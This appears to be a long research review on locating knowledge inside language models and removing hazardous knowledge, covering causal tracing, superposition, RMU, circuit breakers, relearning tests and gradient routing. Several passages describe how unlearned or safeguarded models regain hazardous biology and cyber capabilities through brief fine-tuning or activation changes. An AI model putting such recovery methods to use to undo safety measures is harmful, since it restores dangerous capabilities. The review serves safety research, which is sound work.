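### Knowledge neurons and causal tracing

Two early lines of research suggested that individual facts have identifiable locations. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues linked particular facts to particular neurons. They tested the link by turning the neurons' activity up or down and checking whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly.

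In the same year, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which looks for the places in a network where information about a fact appears as the model processes a prompt. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the Space Needle:

1. The researcher runs the model on the prompt and saves its internal activity. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
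2. The researcher runs it again with random noise added to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run, but copies in the saved activity for one token at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability recovers.

The result can be written as a fraction:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) ÷ (original probability − noisy probability)

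If copying in the activity at one place raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be 0.461 ÷ 0.922, or 0.5. Repeating the third step for every token and layer gives a map of where the information is.

Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in early and middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They then built ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in such a layer to replace a fact with a false one. For example, it can make a model place the Space Needle in another city. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where models store facts.

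Causal tracing tests sufficiency more than necessity. It shows that restoring some activity is enough to bring back the right answer in a damaged run, but another layer might have supplied the same information. The method also changes only the network's activity, not its weights.

### Editing a fact in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues tested whether the location causal tracing gives for a fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, then used ROME to edit it at nine layers and measured how far the probability of the new, false answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

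Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but the edits worked anyway. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6, its default, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At most layers, an edit's success had almost no correlation with the strength of the fact's tracing effect there, and at layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

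ROME almost always worked, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tested other editing methods and other goals. The goal closest to what a safety developer would want was to erase a fact by making the true answer less likely. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The result also held for a second model and a second set of facts.

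They suggest this happens because an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit may therefore leave the original fact in place, and is weak evidence about where the network stored it.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location does matter if researchers look for the right thing. They build on earlier work that divides the recall of a fact into two stages. In the lookup stage, feed-forward layers add information about a subject to its vector, such as the sport that an athlete plays. In the extraction stage, later components pick out that information and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing measure effects on the answer, so they tend to identify components in the extraction stage. If an edit changes only that stage, the model may still look up the true fact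 and be able to express it another way.

To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple probes to read an athlete's sport from the activity at each layer. They chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, since that is where the information enters the vector. They then fine-tuned only those layers to teach the model a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, while trying to preserve everything else. For comparison, they also fine-tuned an equal number of weights in parts chosen by causal tracing, and then the entire model. They did this on three models with seven to nine billion weights.

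Edits to the lookup layers held up best. The fine-tuning used sentences for the model to complete, and when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, the models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the others. To test resistance to tampering, the researchers also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. This recovered about 20% of the facts after edits to the lookup layers, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. In the models edited with causal tracing, probes could still read the true sport from early layers almost perfectly.

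The advantage did not appear in every test. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, for example, most choices of where to edit worked about equally well. The tampering result also comes from a single task. With a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered nothing after any kind of edit, so the test could not distinguish the methods.

Guo and colleagues' results don't show that the athletes' sports were localised in particular weights, because they mostly changed weights rather than deleting them, and the whole feed-forward layers they located also handle many other facts. They come closest to showing this in an additional experiment, where they set selected weights to zero and left the others unchanged. Deleting weights in the lookup layers again gave the most robust results, even when the same number of weights was deleted in each place.

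Together, the two studies suggest that finding where a fact first enters the vector during recall can make an edit harder to reverse, while finding where the fact affects the answer can be nearly useless for choosing where to edit.

### Superposition

Even if researchers find the right layer, the facts within it may overlap. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) discusses the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks need to represent more features than they have neurons. The features then cannot all have perpendicular directions, so they have to share neurons.

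The smallest example has three features, A, B and C, and two neurons. Each feature's direction is given by two numbers, the activations of the two neurons when only that feature is present. The three directions are 120 degrees apart.

| Feature | Both neurons | First neuron deleted | Second neuron deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1/2, √3/2) | (0, √3/2) | (−1/2, 0) |
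| C | (−1/2, −√3/2) | (0, −√3/2) | (−1/2, 0) |

The network can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activity by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −1/2 for both B and C. The network can treat negative values as zero, so it detects only A. But if B and C are present together, the activity adds up to (−1, 0), and the measurement gives only 1/2 for each. Three features can therefore share two neurons without much confusion only if they rarely occur together.

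Suppose a developer wants to remove feature A and keep B and C. Deleting the first neuron erases A completely, but it also reduces the squared lengths of B and C from (1/2)² + (√3/2)² = 1 to (√3/2)² = 3/4 each.

If the developer wants to remove B instead, deleting either neuron alone does not work. Deleting the first leaves most of B in place. Deleting the second leaves a quarter of B's squared length and makes B and C identical, though it does not affect A. The developer could remove the direction of B by subtracting the part of any activity that lies along it, but A and C would each lose a quarter of their squared length.

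Real networks have many more dimensions for features. Removing one feature's direction also removes a share of another feature's squared length, equal to cos² of the angle between them. That share is 1/4 at 120 degrees, but it averages only 1/4,000 for two random directions in a vector of 4,000 numbers. Superposition is therefore a bigger obstacle to deleting neurons than to deleting directions, provided a researcher can find the right directions. The damage may still add up if a subject involves thousands of features, and features for closely related subjects probably overlap more than random ones do. Removing hazardous virology would then put ordinary virology most at risk.

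### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find these directions. Rathi and Radford used one to label medical words. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity, x, from a long list of directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The list is usually much longer than x, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so most of the f values are zero for any given token. In the example with three features, a successful autoencoder would represent the activity (−1/2, √3/2) as B at strength 1, with the other two features at zero. A researcher can then read the texts in which each feature is active and try to describe what it represents.

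The autoencoder's approximation leaves out a lot. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that when researchers replaced the activity at one point in a language model with the best autoencoders' reconstruction of it, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Newer autoencoders may lose less. But anything missing from the reconstruction is also missing from the list of features, so a researcher who searches that list for a rare piece of knowledge might wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

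An autoencoder also describes a network's activity rather than its weights. It can show that a model is representing the Space Needle at a certain layer, but not which weights produced that representation or what later layers do with it. Circuit tracing tries to fill in these steps. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes it as a way to follow the "step-by-step" computation behind a model's response to a single prompt. One tool for this is a transcoder, which resembles an autoencoder but learns to predict a component's output from its input. In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), nuppal explains how to replace both the attention and feed-forward components of GPT-2 with transcoders, then follow which features activate which others.

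This gives a much more detailed account of a single answer than causal tracing does. But the transcoders are approximations too, and the circuit found for one prompt may not be the only way the model can reach the answer. A developer who disabled that circuit would still have to check whether the model could answer the same question when it was worded differently.

The two best-known teams in this field have since turned away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle more directly. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours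 work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. This is only weak evidence that dangerous capabilities are diffuse, because a developer does not need a complete account of a model to remove one capability.

### Whether neurons are as tangled as they look

Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately, and estimated that roughly 90% of these had one main function and about another 7% had two related functions.

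*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how many neurons a model uses at once. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The weakest neurons differ from token to token, so this result does not show that 92.2% of the neurons could be permanently deleted.

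That result came from one model. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 series, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token because it has so many more in total.

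Neurons with clear functions would make a network easier to read, but not necessarily make its knowledge easier to delete. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting this neuron to remove knowledge of the tool could also affect knowledge of the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so the paper describes facts as distributed but still readable.

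A neuron can also represent too broad a category to isolate a specific capability. Cammarata found that image models with fewer neurons use broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. If language models do the same, a small model might have a coherent neuron for infectious disease but none for the part of the subject a developer wants to remove.

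### Skills that share neurons

Skills may be harder to separate than facts because some skills depend on others. Michaud and colleagues studied this in very small networks that learned to tell whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string was odd or even. Simple tasks used one short set of positions, and combined tasks used several sets together.

In one experiment, researchers trained 40 networks on four simple tasks and the combination of all four, and 27 learned the combined task. Another 40 networks were trained on the combined task alone, and none learned it, even after two billion examples. The likely reason is that a network first learns the simple tasks and then combines their answers. If so, the combined skill relies on the neurons that perform the simple ones, and a developer could not delete the simple skills without losing the combined one.

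A developer usually has the opposite problem and needs to remove one skill while keeping another of the same kind. In a second experiment, each network learned two combined tasks that used separate sets of positions. Michaud and colleagues deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the first combined task with a little retraining. Often, the retraining partly restored the second task too, so the two skills had shared neurons even though the tasks had no positions in common.

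How many neurons the two tasks shared depended on the network's random starting point. In some networks, deleting neurons this way permanently removed the ability to do the second task. The tasks were the same in every network, so their location was partly an accident of training, and even a precise map of one model might be of little use for the next. When the researchers trained the networks further on the first task, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could delete more neurons and the ability to do the second task did not return.

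The experiment used toy networks and artificial tasks. Language models have far more neurons and learn skills that overlap in meaning, so the amount of neuron sharing could be quite different. Still, the experiment shows that unrelated skills can share neurons even when the training task does not favour sharing.

### Separating recall from reasoning

Some kinds of knowledge seem to be separable in bulk. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the weights of OLMo 2 7B by how many different texts rely on them. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values, and estimated it with K-FAC, an approximation that some influence functions also use.

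The method depends on averaging over many texts. Suppose a model has seen 1,000 texts. One direction in the weights has a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. Another matters only for reciting one memorised text. Its curvature is 100 for that text and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.1. The second direction matters far more for the memorised text, but the loss is flatter along it on average. Directions with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for specialised knowledge.

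The researchers estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix W in the feed-forward layers they edited, they wrote W as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each vⱼ is a direction in the matrix's input, each uᵢ is a direction in its output, and Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly the matrix connects them. K-FAC gives each component a curvature score, λᵢμⱼ, the product of one number for the output direction (λᵢ) and one for the input direction (μⱼ). If the λ values were 3 and 1 and the μ values were 2 and 1, the four scores would be 6, 3, 2 and 1. To keep at least 90% of the total of 12, the method would keep the three components with the highest scores and delete the fourth.

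Deleting the low-curvature components made the model much less likely to recite memorised passages, including ones the researchers had not used to choose what to delete. It also consistently harmed factual recall and arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues suggest that both rely on specialised directions in the weights. Logical reasoning and the ability to answer from a passage in the prompt survived and sometimes improved. Filtering had a similar effect in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

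The arithmetic result also shows that one ability can have several necessary parts. Bair and colleagues damaged mathematical ability by switching off a few attention heads, while Merullo and colleagues damaged arithmetic by editing feed-forward layers. The heads may bring the right numbers together and the feed-forward layers may supply the answers, but neither study tested this.

The method is too coarse for removing a single subject. It separates widely used directions from specialised ones, and hazardous biology and the dates of medieval battles would both count as specialised. It also removes many components at once, so it does not show that any particular fact is stored in its own small part of the network.

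### Evidence on hazardous knowledge

Very little of this research deals with hazardous knowledge. Hase and colleagues studied statements such as where a university is, Guo and colleagues' main experiments were about athletes, and Michaud and colleagues' networks counted 1s. These subjects suit research on mechanisms because the answers are short and easy to check, but Hase and colleagues warn that other forms of knowledge may behave differently. The largest set of individually chosen facts that Guo and colleagues edited was also small, with 64 facts, whereas WMDP has over a thousand questions on biology alone.

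If hazardous knowledge resembles the facts in these studies, it probably passes through identifiable layers but involves many neurons, some of which are also used for harmless knowledge. Bair and colleagues' weak results for attention heads on WMDP are consistent with this, and also with most of the knowledge being in the feed-forward layers.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap took published models that other researchers had trained to forget the hazardous cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests, and compared their neurons with those of the original models. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so the models' lower scores were poor evidence about where it had been stored.

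## Removing knowledge from a trained network

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a finished model rather than cut anything out of it, so a method's failure to remove some knowledge does not show that the knowledge is diffuse in the weights. A compact piece of knowledge should be easy to cut out, but it could still survive fine-tuning. These methods fine-tune the model on two collections of text, a forget set about the forget domain and a retain set about other things. The aim is to disrupt the model on the first and leave it unchanged on the second.

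### RMU

Li and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) together with WMDP. RMU acts on the vector that one chosen layer produces for each token. Call this vector a in the original model and a′ in the model under training. Before training, the researcher draws a random direction u, with length 1, and keeps it fixed. Training then minimises a total of two losses:

forget loss = average of ‖a′ − c·u‖² over tokens in the forget set

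retain loss = average of ‖a′ − a‖² over tokens in the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The number c sets the target vector's length, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

Suppose the original vector for a token in a virology paper is (3, 4), the random direction is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 20. The target is (16, 12), and the forget loss starts at 13² + 8² = 233. Training moves the vector towards a point unrelated to virology and four times as far from zero as the original. Li and colleagues found that later layers process such long vectors poorly. For an ordinary token, the retain loss keeps the vector near its original value.

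For biology, the forget set consisted of the papers the WMDP questions were based on, not the questions themselves. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, because the model tended to relearn the removed material from text closer in subject to the forget set.

The next table gives the scores Li and colleagues reported in 2024. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and later tests changed how researchers interpret the results.

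| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell only slightly and it kept its knowledge of general biology, but it lost much more in introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to preserve. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for pushing the whole activation vector regardless of individual features, even though the model represents different kinds of knowledge in overlapping directions.

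The biology scores after RMU are also suspiciously low. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model, which probably lacked the knowledge, still got about 40% on the same questions, presumably with the help of clues in the answers. RMU seems to have damaged its model's handling of the whole subject, including its ability to guess.

### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, developed circuit breaking from the same idea. They wanted to stop a model partway through a harmful answer, whatever the subject. RMU needs a random target and a well-chosen value of c. Circuit breaking only requires the new vector to be orthogonal to the original, meaning at right angles to it:

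rerouting loss = max(0, cos(a, a′)) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖a′ − a‖ on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example, the original vector (3, 4) could become (4, −3), because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Any other vector at right angles to the original would work equally well, whatever its length. Because the loss is the maximum of the cosine and zero, turning the vector further, towards the opposite direction, does not reduce it. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the other loss until the two count equally.

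On Llama 3 8B, this method reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, and barely changed the model's conversation score. O'Brien and colleagues adapted the method to biology by training adapters at six layers. It also stopped their models from using passages in the prompt, so it evidently disrupts the processing of a subject as well as the recall of facts.

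Neither RMU nor circuit breaking includes a loss term that measures what the weights still encode. RMU changes the weights of only three neighbouring layers, so anything stored in the other layers remains. For circuit breaking, Zou and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter and left the original weights unchanged.

### Hidden and erased knowledge

Li and colleagues announced WMDP together with CUT, an early version of RMU, and wrote that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". They had some evidence for this. Probes trained on the unlearned models' internal activity found the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated attack that got answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps got gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But RMU scrambles the activity that the probes read, so the probes could fail even if the knowledge were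 still in the weights.

Later tests suggest that RMU mostly hides hazardous knowledge rather than removing it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, fine-tuning a model treated with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights. In another test, biology accuracy returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without any change to the weights. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis of the Zephyr model, reaches a similar conclusion.

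A low score is poor evidence of erasure, because researchers can produce one without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects Zephyr's activations while the model runs, leaving all the knowledge in the network. It lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, below the figure Li and colleagues reported for RMU, and reduced the model's MMLU score by less than a point. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that many methods that do change the weights also rely on test scores, assuming that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to reveal any remaining knowledge.

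Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has erased the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model that had learned the other year. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning process,

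I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Knowledge is hidden if this is above zero but the model does not give the answer. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a language model, so researchers rely on indirect signs, many of which measure how quickly a model relearns the removed material. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning speed is hard to interpret without a baseline, since fast recovery could mean that the knowledge was hidden or just that the material is easy to learn. Training on the removed facts also teaches them again.

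### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that reveal nothing about each other, such as the dates of separate events. They applied unlearning to all the facts in a set, then retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. If the model can recall the facts left out of retraining, they must have been in the weights all along.

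The researchers used Llama 3 8B and four sets of questions: the years of twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented birthdays. The model already knew much of the first three from pretraining, and they taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. For each set, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. They compared RMU with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers. Gradient difference runs training in reverse on the forget set, making its text less likely, while training normally on the retain set. In the main comparison, they allowed each method to reduce performance on the retain set by at most 5%.

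They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Allowing more damage to other abilities did not prevent recovery. Even when RMU was strengthened until the model was only guessing on the retain set, most of the removed years were still recovered.

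The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it somewhat overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 80% of the original's lead over guessing. With 157 questions and two runs, each accuracy is also uncertain by up to about 5.5 points. Neither problem changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge had been hidden.

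Deeb and Roger also checked their test. Retraining a model that had never seen the birthdays raised its accuracy to 31.2% at most, so learning some birthdays did not reveal the others. They then built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden, by teaching it birthdays using only the first half of its layers and unlearning some of them using only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

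If retraining had recovered nothing, the result would have been harder to interpret. A method could hide each fact in a different way, so that retraining on some would not bring back the others even though the network still contained them all. The test also does not work for skills such as coding, because training on one part of a skill improves the rest.

### Newer methods

Developers of unlearning methods now often try to make unlearning hard to reverse. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common method, trains a model to move away from its original predictions on the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that NPO leaves the model in a sharp minimum, a point where small changes to the weights can undo the unlearning. Some newer methods therefore train the model towards flatter regions.

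*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested one such method on Zephyr. After NPO alone, accuracy on WMDP biology was 26%, but fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised it to 63%, roughly the original model's level. When the new method was added to NPO, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy only to 36%. This is a clear improvement, but 60 samples is a very small amount of fine-tuning. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning.

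Developers' own tests also tend to overstate how well defences resist fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other researchers test the models, the best withstand only around several hundred steps. Methods that last longer usually do serious harm to the model's general knowledge and fluency. In *SAUL* (2026), researchers tuned several methods until their WMDP scores were almost identical and close to chance. One then scored 53.5% on MMLU, while another, designed to resist relearning, scored 41.4%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) likewise concludes that low WMDP accuracy alone does not show that a model has forgotten selectively.

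### Whether failure means the knowledge is diffuse

Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that no method applied after pretraining can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. The reason might be that this knowledge is too widely spread or too entangled with other knowledge. But unlearning could also fail because it changes only the model's outputs or the wrong part of the network. For example, Guo and colleagues' edits were harder to reverse when they targeted the layers that look up facts.

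Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can appear from its outputs to have unlearned something perfectly and still relearn it quickly. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched those of the English-only model on text in both languages. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same result when the knowledge to be removed was multiplication and division.

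The bilingual model must have kept something useful for Korean in its weights, although its outputs showed almost no trace of it. This would have happened whether its Korean was in a handful of neurons or spread over the whole network, because nothing in the training required the model to remove it. So if a method that trains on outputs fails to remove knowledge, that is very weak evidence that the knowledge is diffuse. RMU and circuit breaking train on internal activity instead, but the same objection applies, because the layers after the disrupted one can keep the knowledge stored in them.

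### Training a fresh network

Lee and colleagues also found a way to make unlearning harder to reverse. They applied a standard method such as RMU, then trained a new network with random starting weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. This is called distillation, and AI companies already use it to make smaller models. The copies relearned the forget domain much more slowly than the unlearned models. Some were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, a baseline that most studies of relearning speed lack.

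Distillation takes a lot of compute, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random numbers

Here α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. The researchers then trained the damaged network to match the unlearned model again. The more they damaged it, the longer the repair took and the harder the forget domain was to relearn. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

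The results on WMDP were weaker. With Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, the method slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, but it also lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Some competing methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Distillation would work just as well whether the knowledge was localised in the old network's weights or spread throughout them, because the new network doesn't inherit any of those weights and nobody has to find the knowledge. The new network learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it has little chance to pick up knowledge that doesn't appear in them. The success of distillation is therefore not evidence that the knowledge was localised.

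Distillation does show that the unwanted ability was separable from the others. The copies learned English without Korean and addition without multiplication, so the wanted abilities did not depend on the unwanted ones. The unlearned model's outputs in effect act as filtered training data, so this is closer to evidence of localisation in data than in weights. However, Korean and English are easy to separate, and given the loss on MMLU, it is unclear how far the same is true of hazardous biology.

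### When a small forget set is enough

Successful unlearning is no better than failed unlearning at showing where knowledge is stored. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) takes a near-chance WMDP score as a sign that its method helps to locate compact channels for safety-relevant behaviour. But redirecting activity produced a similar score without changing any weights, so the score shows at most that the model's access to the knowledge can be interrupted at a compact place, not that the knowledge itself was stored compactly.

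In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to Zephyr using only a random part of the forget set, and trained for longer to compensate. Their result looks even more like localisation.

| Share of the forget set used | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| Random 5% | 28.0% | 56.7% |
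| Random 10% | 27.6% | 56.7% |
| All | 30.5% | 57.5% |

Even 1% was enough with more than 70 training passes over it. Choosing the documents carefully made little difference. Training only on keywords that a language model picked out of the selected documents achieved most of the effect.

Unlearning with a random twentieth of the forget set reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions nearly to the level of guessing, even though that sample is unlikely to cover the answers to most of them. The method must therefore have blocked the subject as a whole, probably through features that respond to its vocabulary. This does not mean that the model had learned its biology from a few documents, because the forget set is a sample of text used to specify what to disrupt and need not include the documents the model learned from.

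The unlearned models also wrote less coherently than Rathi and Radford's model, which had never learned medicine. When Pal and colleagues gave the unlearned models the start of a passage about bacteria in urine samples, the models continued it with strings of symbols and broken words. Rathi and Radford's model gave a fluent but wrong answer about colds.

Deeb and Roger found the reverse effect, in which retraining on some facts brought back unrelated ones. A shared block on the subject would explain both results, because training on a few documents would be enough to put it in place and training on a few facts would be enough to lift it. The block would then be compact, but the knowledge behind it could be localised or diffuse.

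Another explanation Pal and colleagues offer for their result is that the documents in the forget set are so similar that most are redundant. They suspect the effect would be much weaker with a more varied set. In some tests with NPO, models unlearned on a small part of the set also recovered their knowledge faster than models unlearned on more of it when the researchers fine-tuned them on unrelated mathematics problems.

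The invented birthdays are the best evidence in these studies that how a model stores facts matters too. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers failed to remove what Llama had learned in pretraining, but they did much better on the birthdays it had learned in fine-tuning. The recovery rate for the birthdays was below 35%, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, which would mean that pretraining stores facts more deeply or in more places. However, they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and RMU failed to remove even those.

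## Training a network to keep knowledge in removable parts

Developers apply unlearning after ordinary training has already determined where knowledge is stored in the weights. Dangerous knowledge might be diffuse only because nobody trained the network to keep it in one place. Developers could instead choose in advance which part of the network will hold that knowledge, then delete that part after training.

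### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to do this. It has three steps:

1. Label some of the training data as belonging to the forget domain.
2. During training, let the labelled text change only a chosen part of the network.
3. Delete that part.

Gradient routing changes only the learning step, so the whole network still processes every passage and helps to predict it. The gradient for a weight is a product of factors, one for each step between that weight and the loss, and gradient routing multiplies in an extra factor that depends on the text. A factor of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and a factor of 0 stops the weight from learning from that text.

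Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The forget domain was all stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about 20% of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed selected words from the forest stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. They then fine-tuned the model very briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

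When every forest story had a label, filtering was the hardest method to undo by retraining on 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more knowledge of forest stories than filtering did, even after retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, more so as more text was routed.

In a larger test, the researchers used a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 common words related to virology, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on papers from the WMDP forget set, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web text. The model evidently depended on those neurons for much more than virology, as also happened in *Memorization Sinks*.

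Most of this damage was easy to repair. The researchers fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on ordinary text, then retrained it on two of the virology papers. Afterwards, its loss on other virology papers was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. On a typical prediction, the model's probability for the correct token was about 83% of its original value for virology and 97% for ordinary text. Gradient routing had therefore isolated some of the model's knowledge of virology, but not a large share of it.

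### Absorption

The main reason to use gradient routing, rather than use the same labels to filter the data, is absorption, the tendency of unlabelled text on a subject to be learned in the same place as the labelled text. Cloud and colleagues attribute absorption to features that the removable part learns from the labelled text. When an unlabelled passage on the same subject comes up, those features are active and help to predict it. The loss is then already low, so training puts little pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

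Filtering has no such protection against missing labels. If a filter misses half the virology papers, training on the missed papers updates all the model's weights.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed the token "California" to one of the numbers in each token's vector. After training, increasing that number made the model write about California. The number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words. In the virology test, the loss on unrouted words also stayed 0.17 above its original level.

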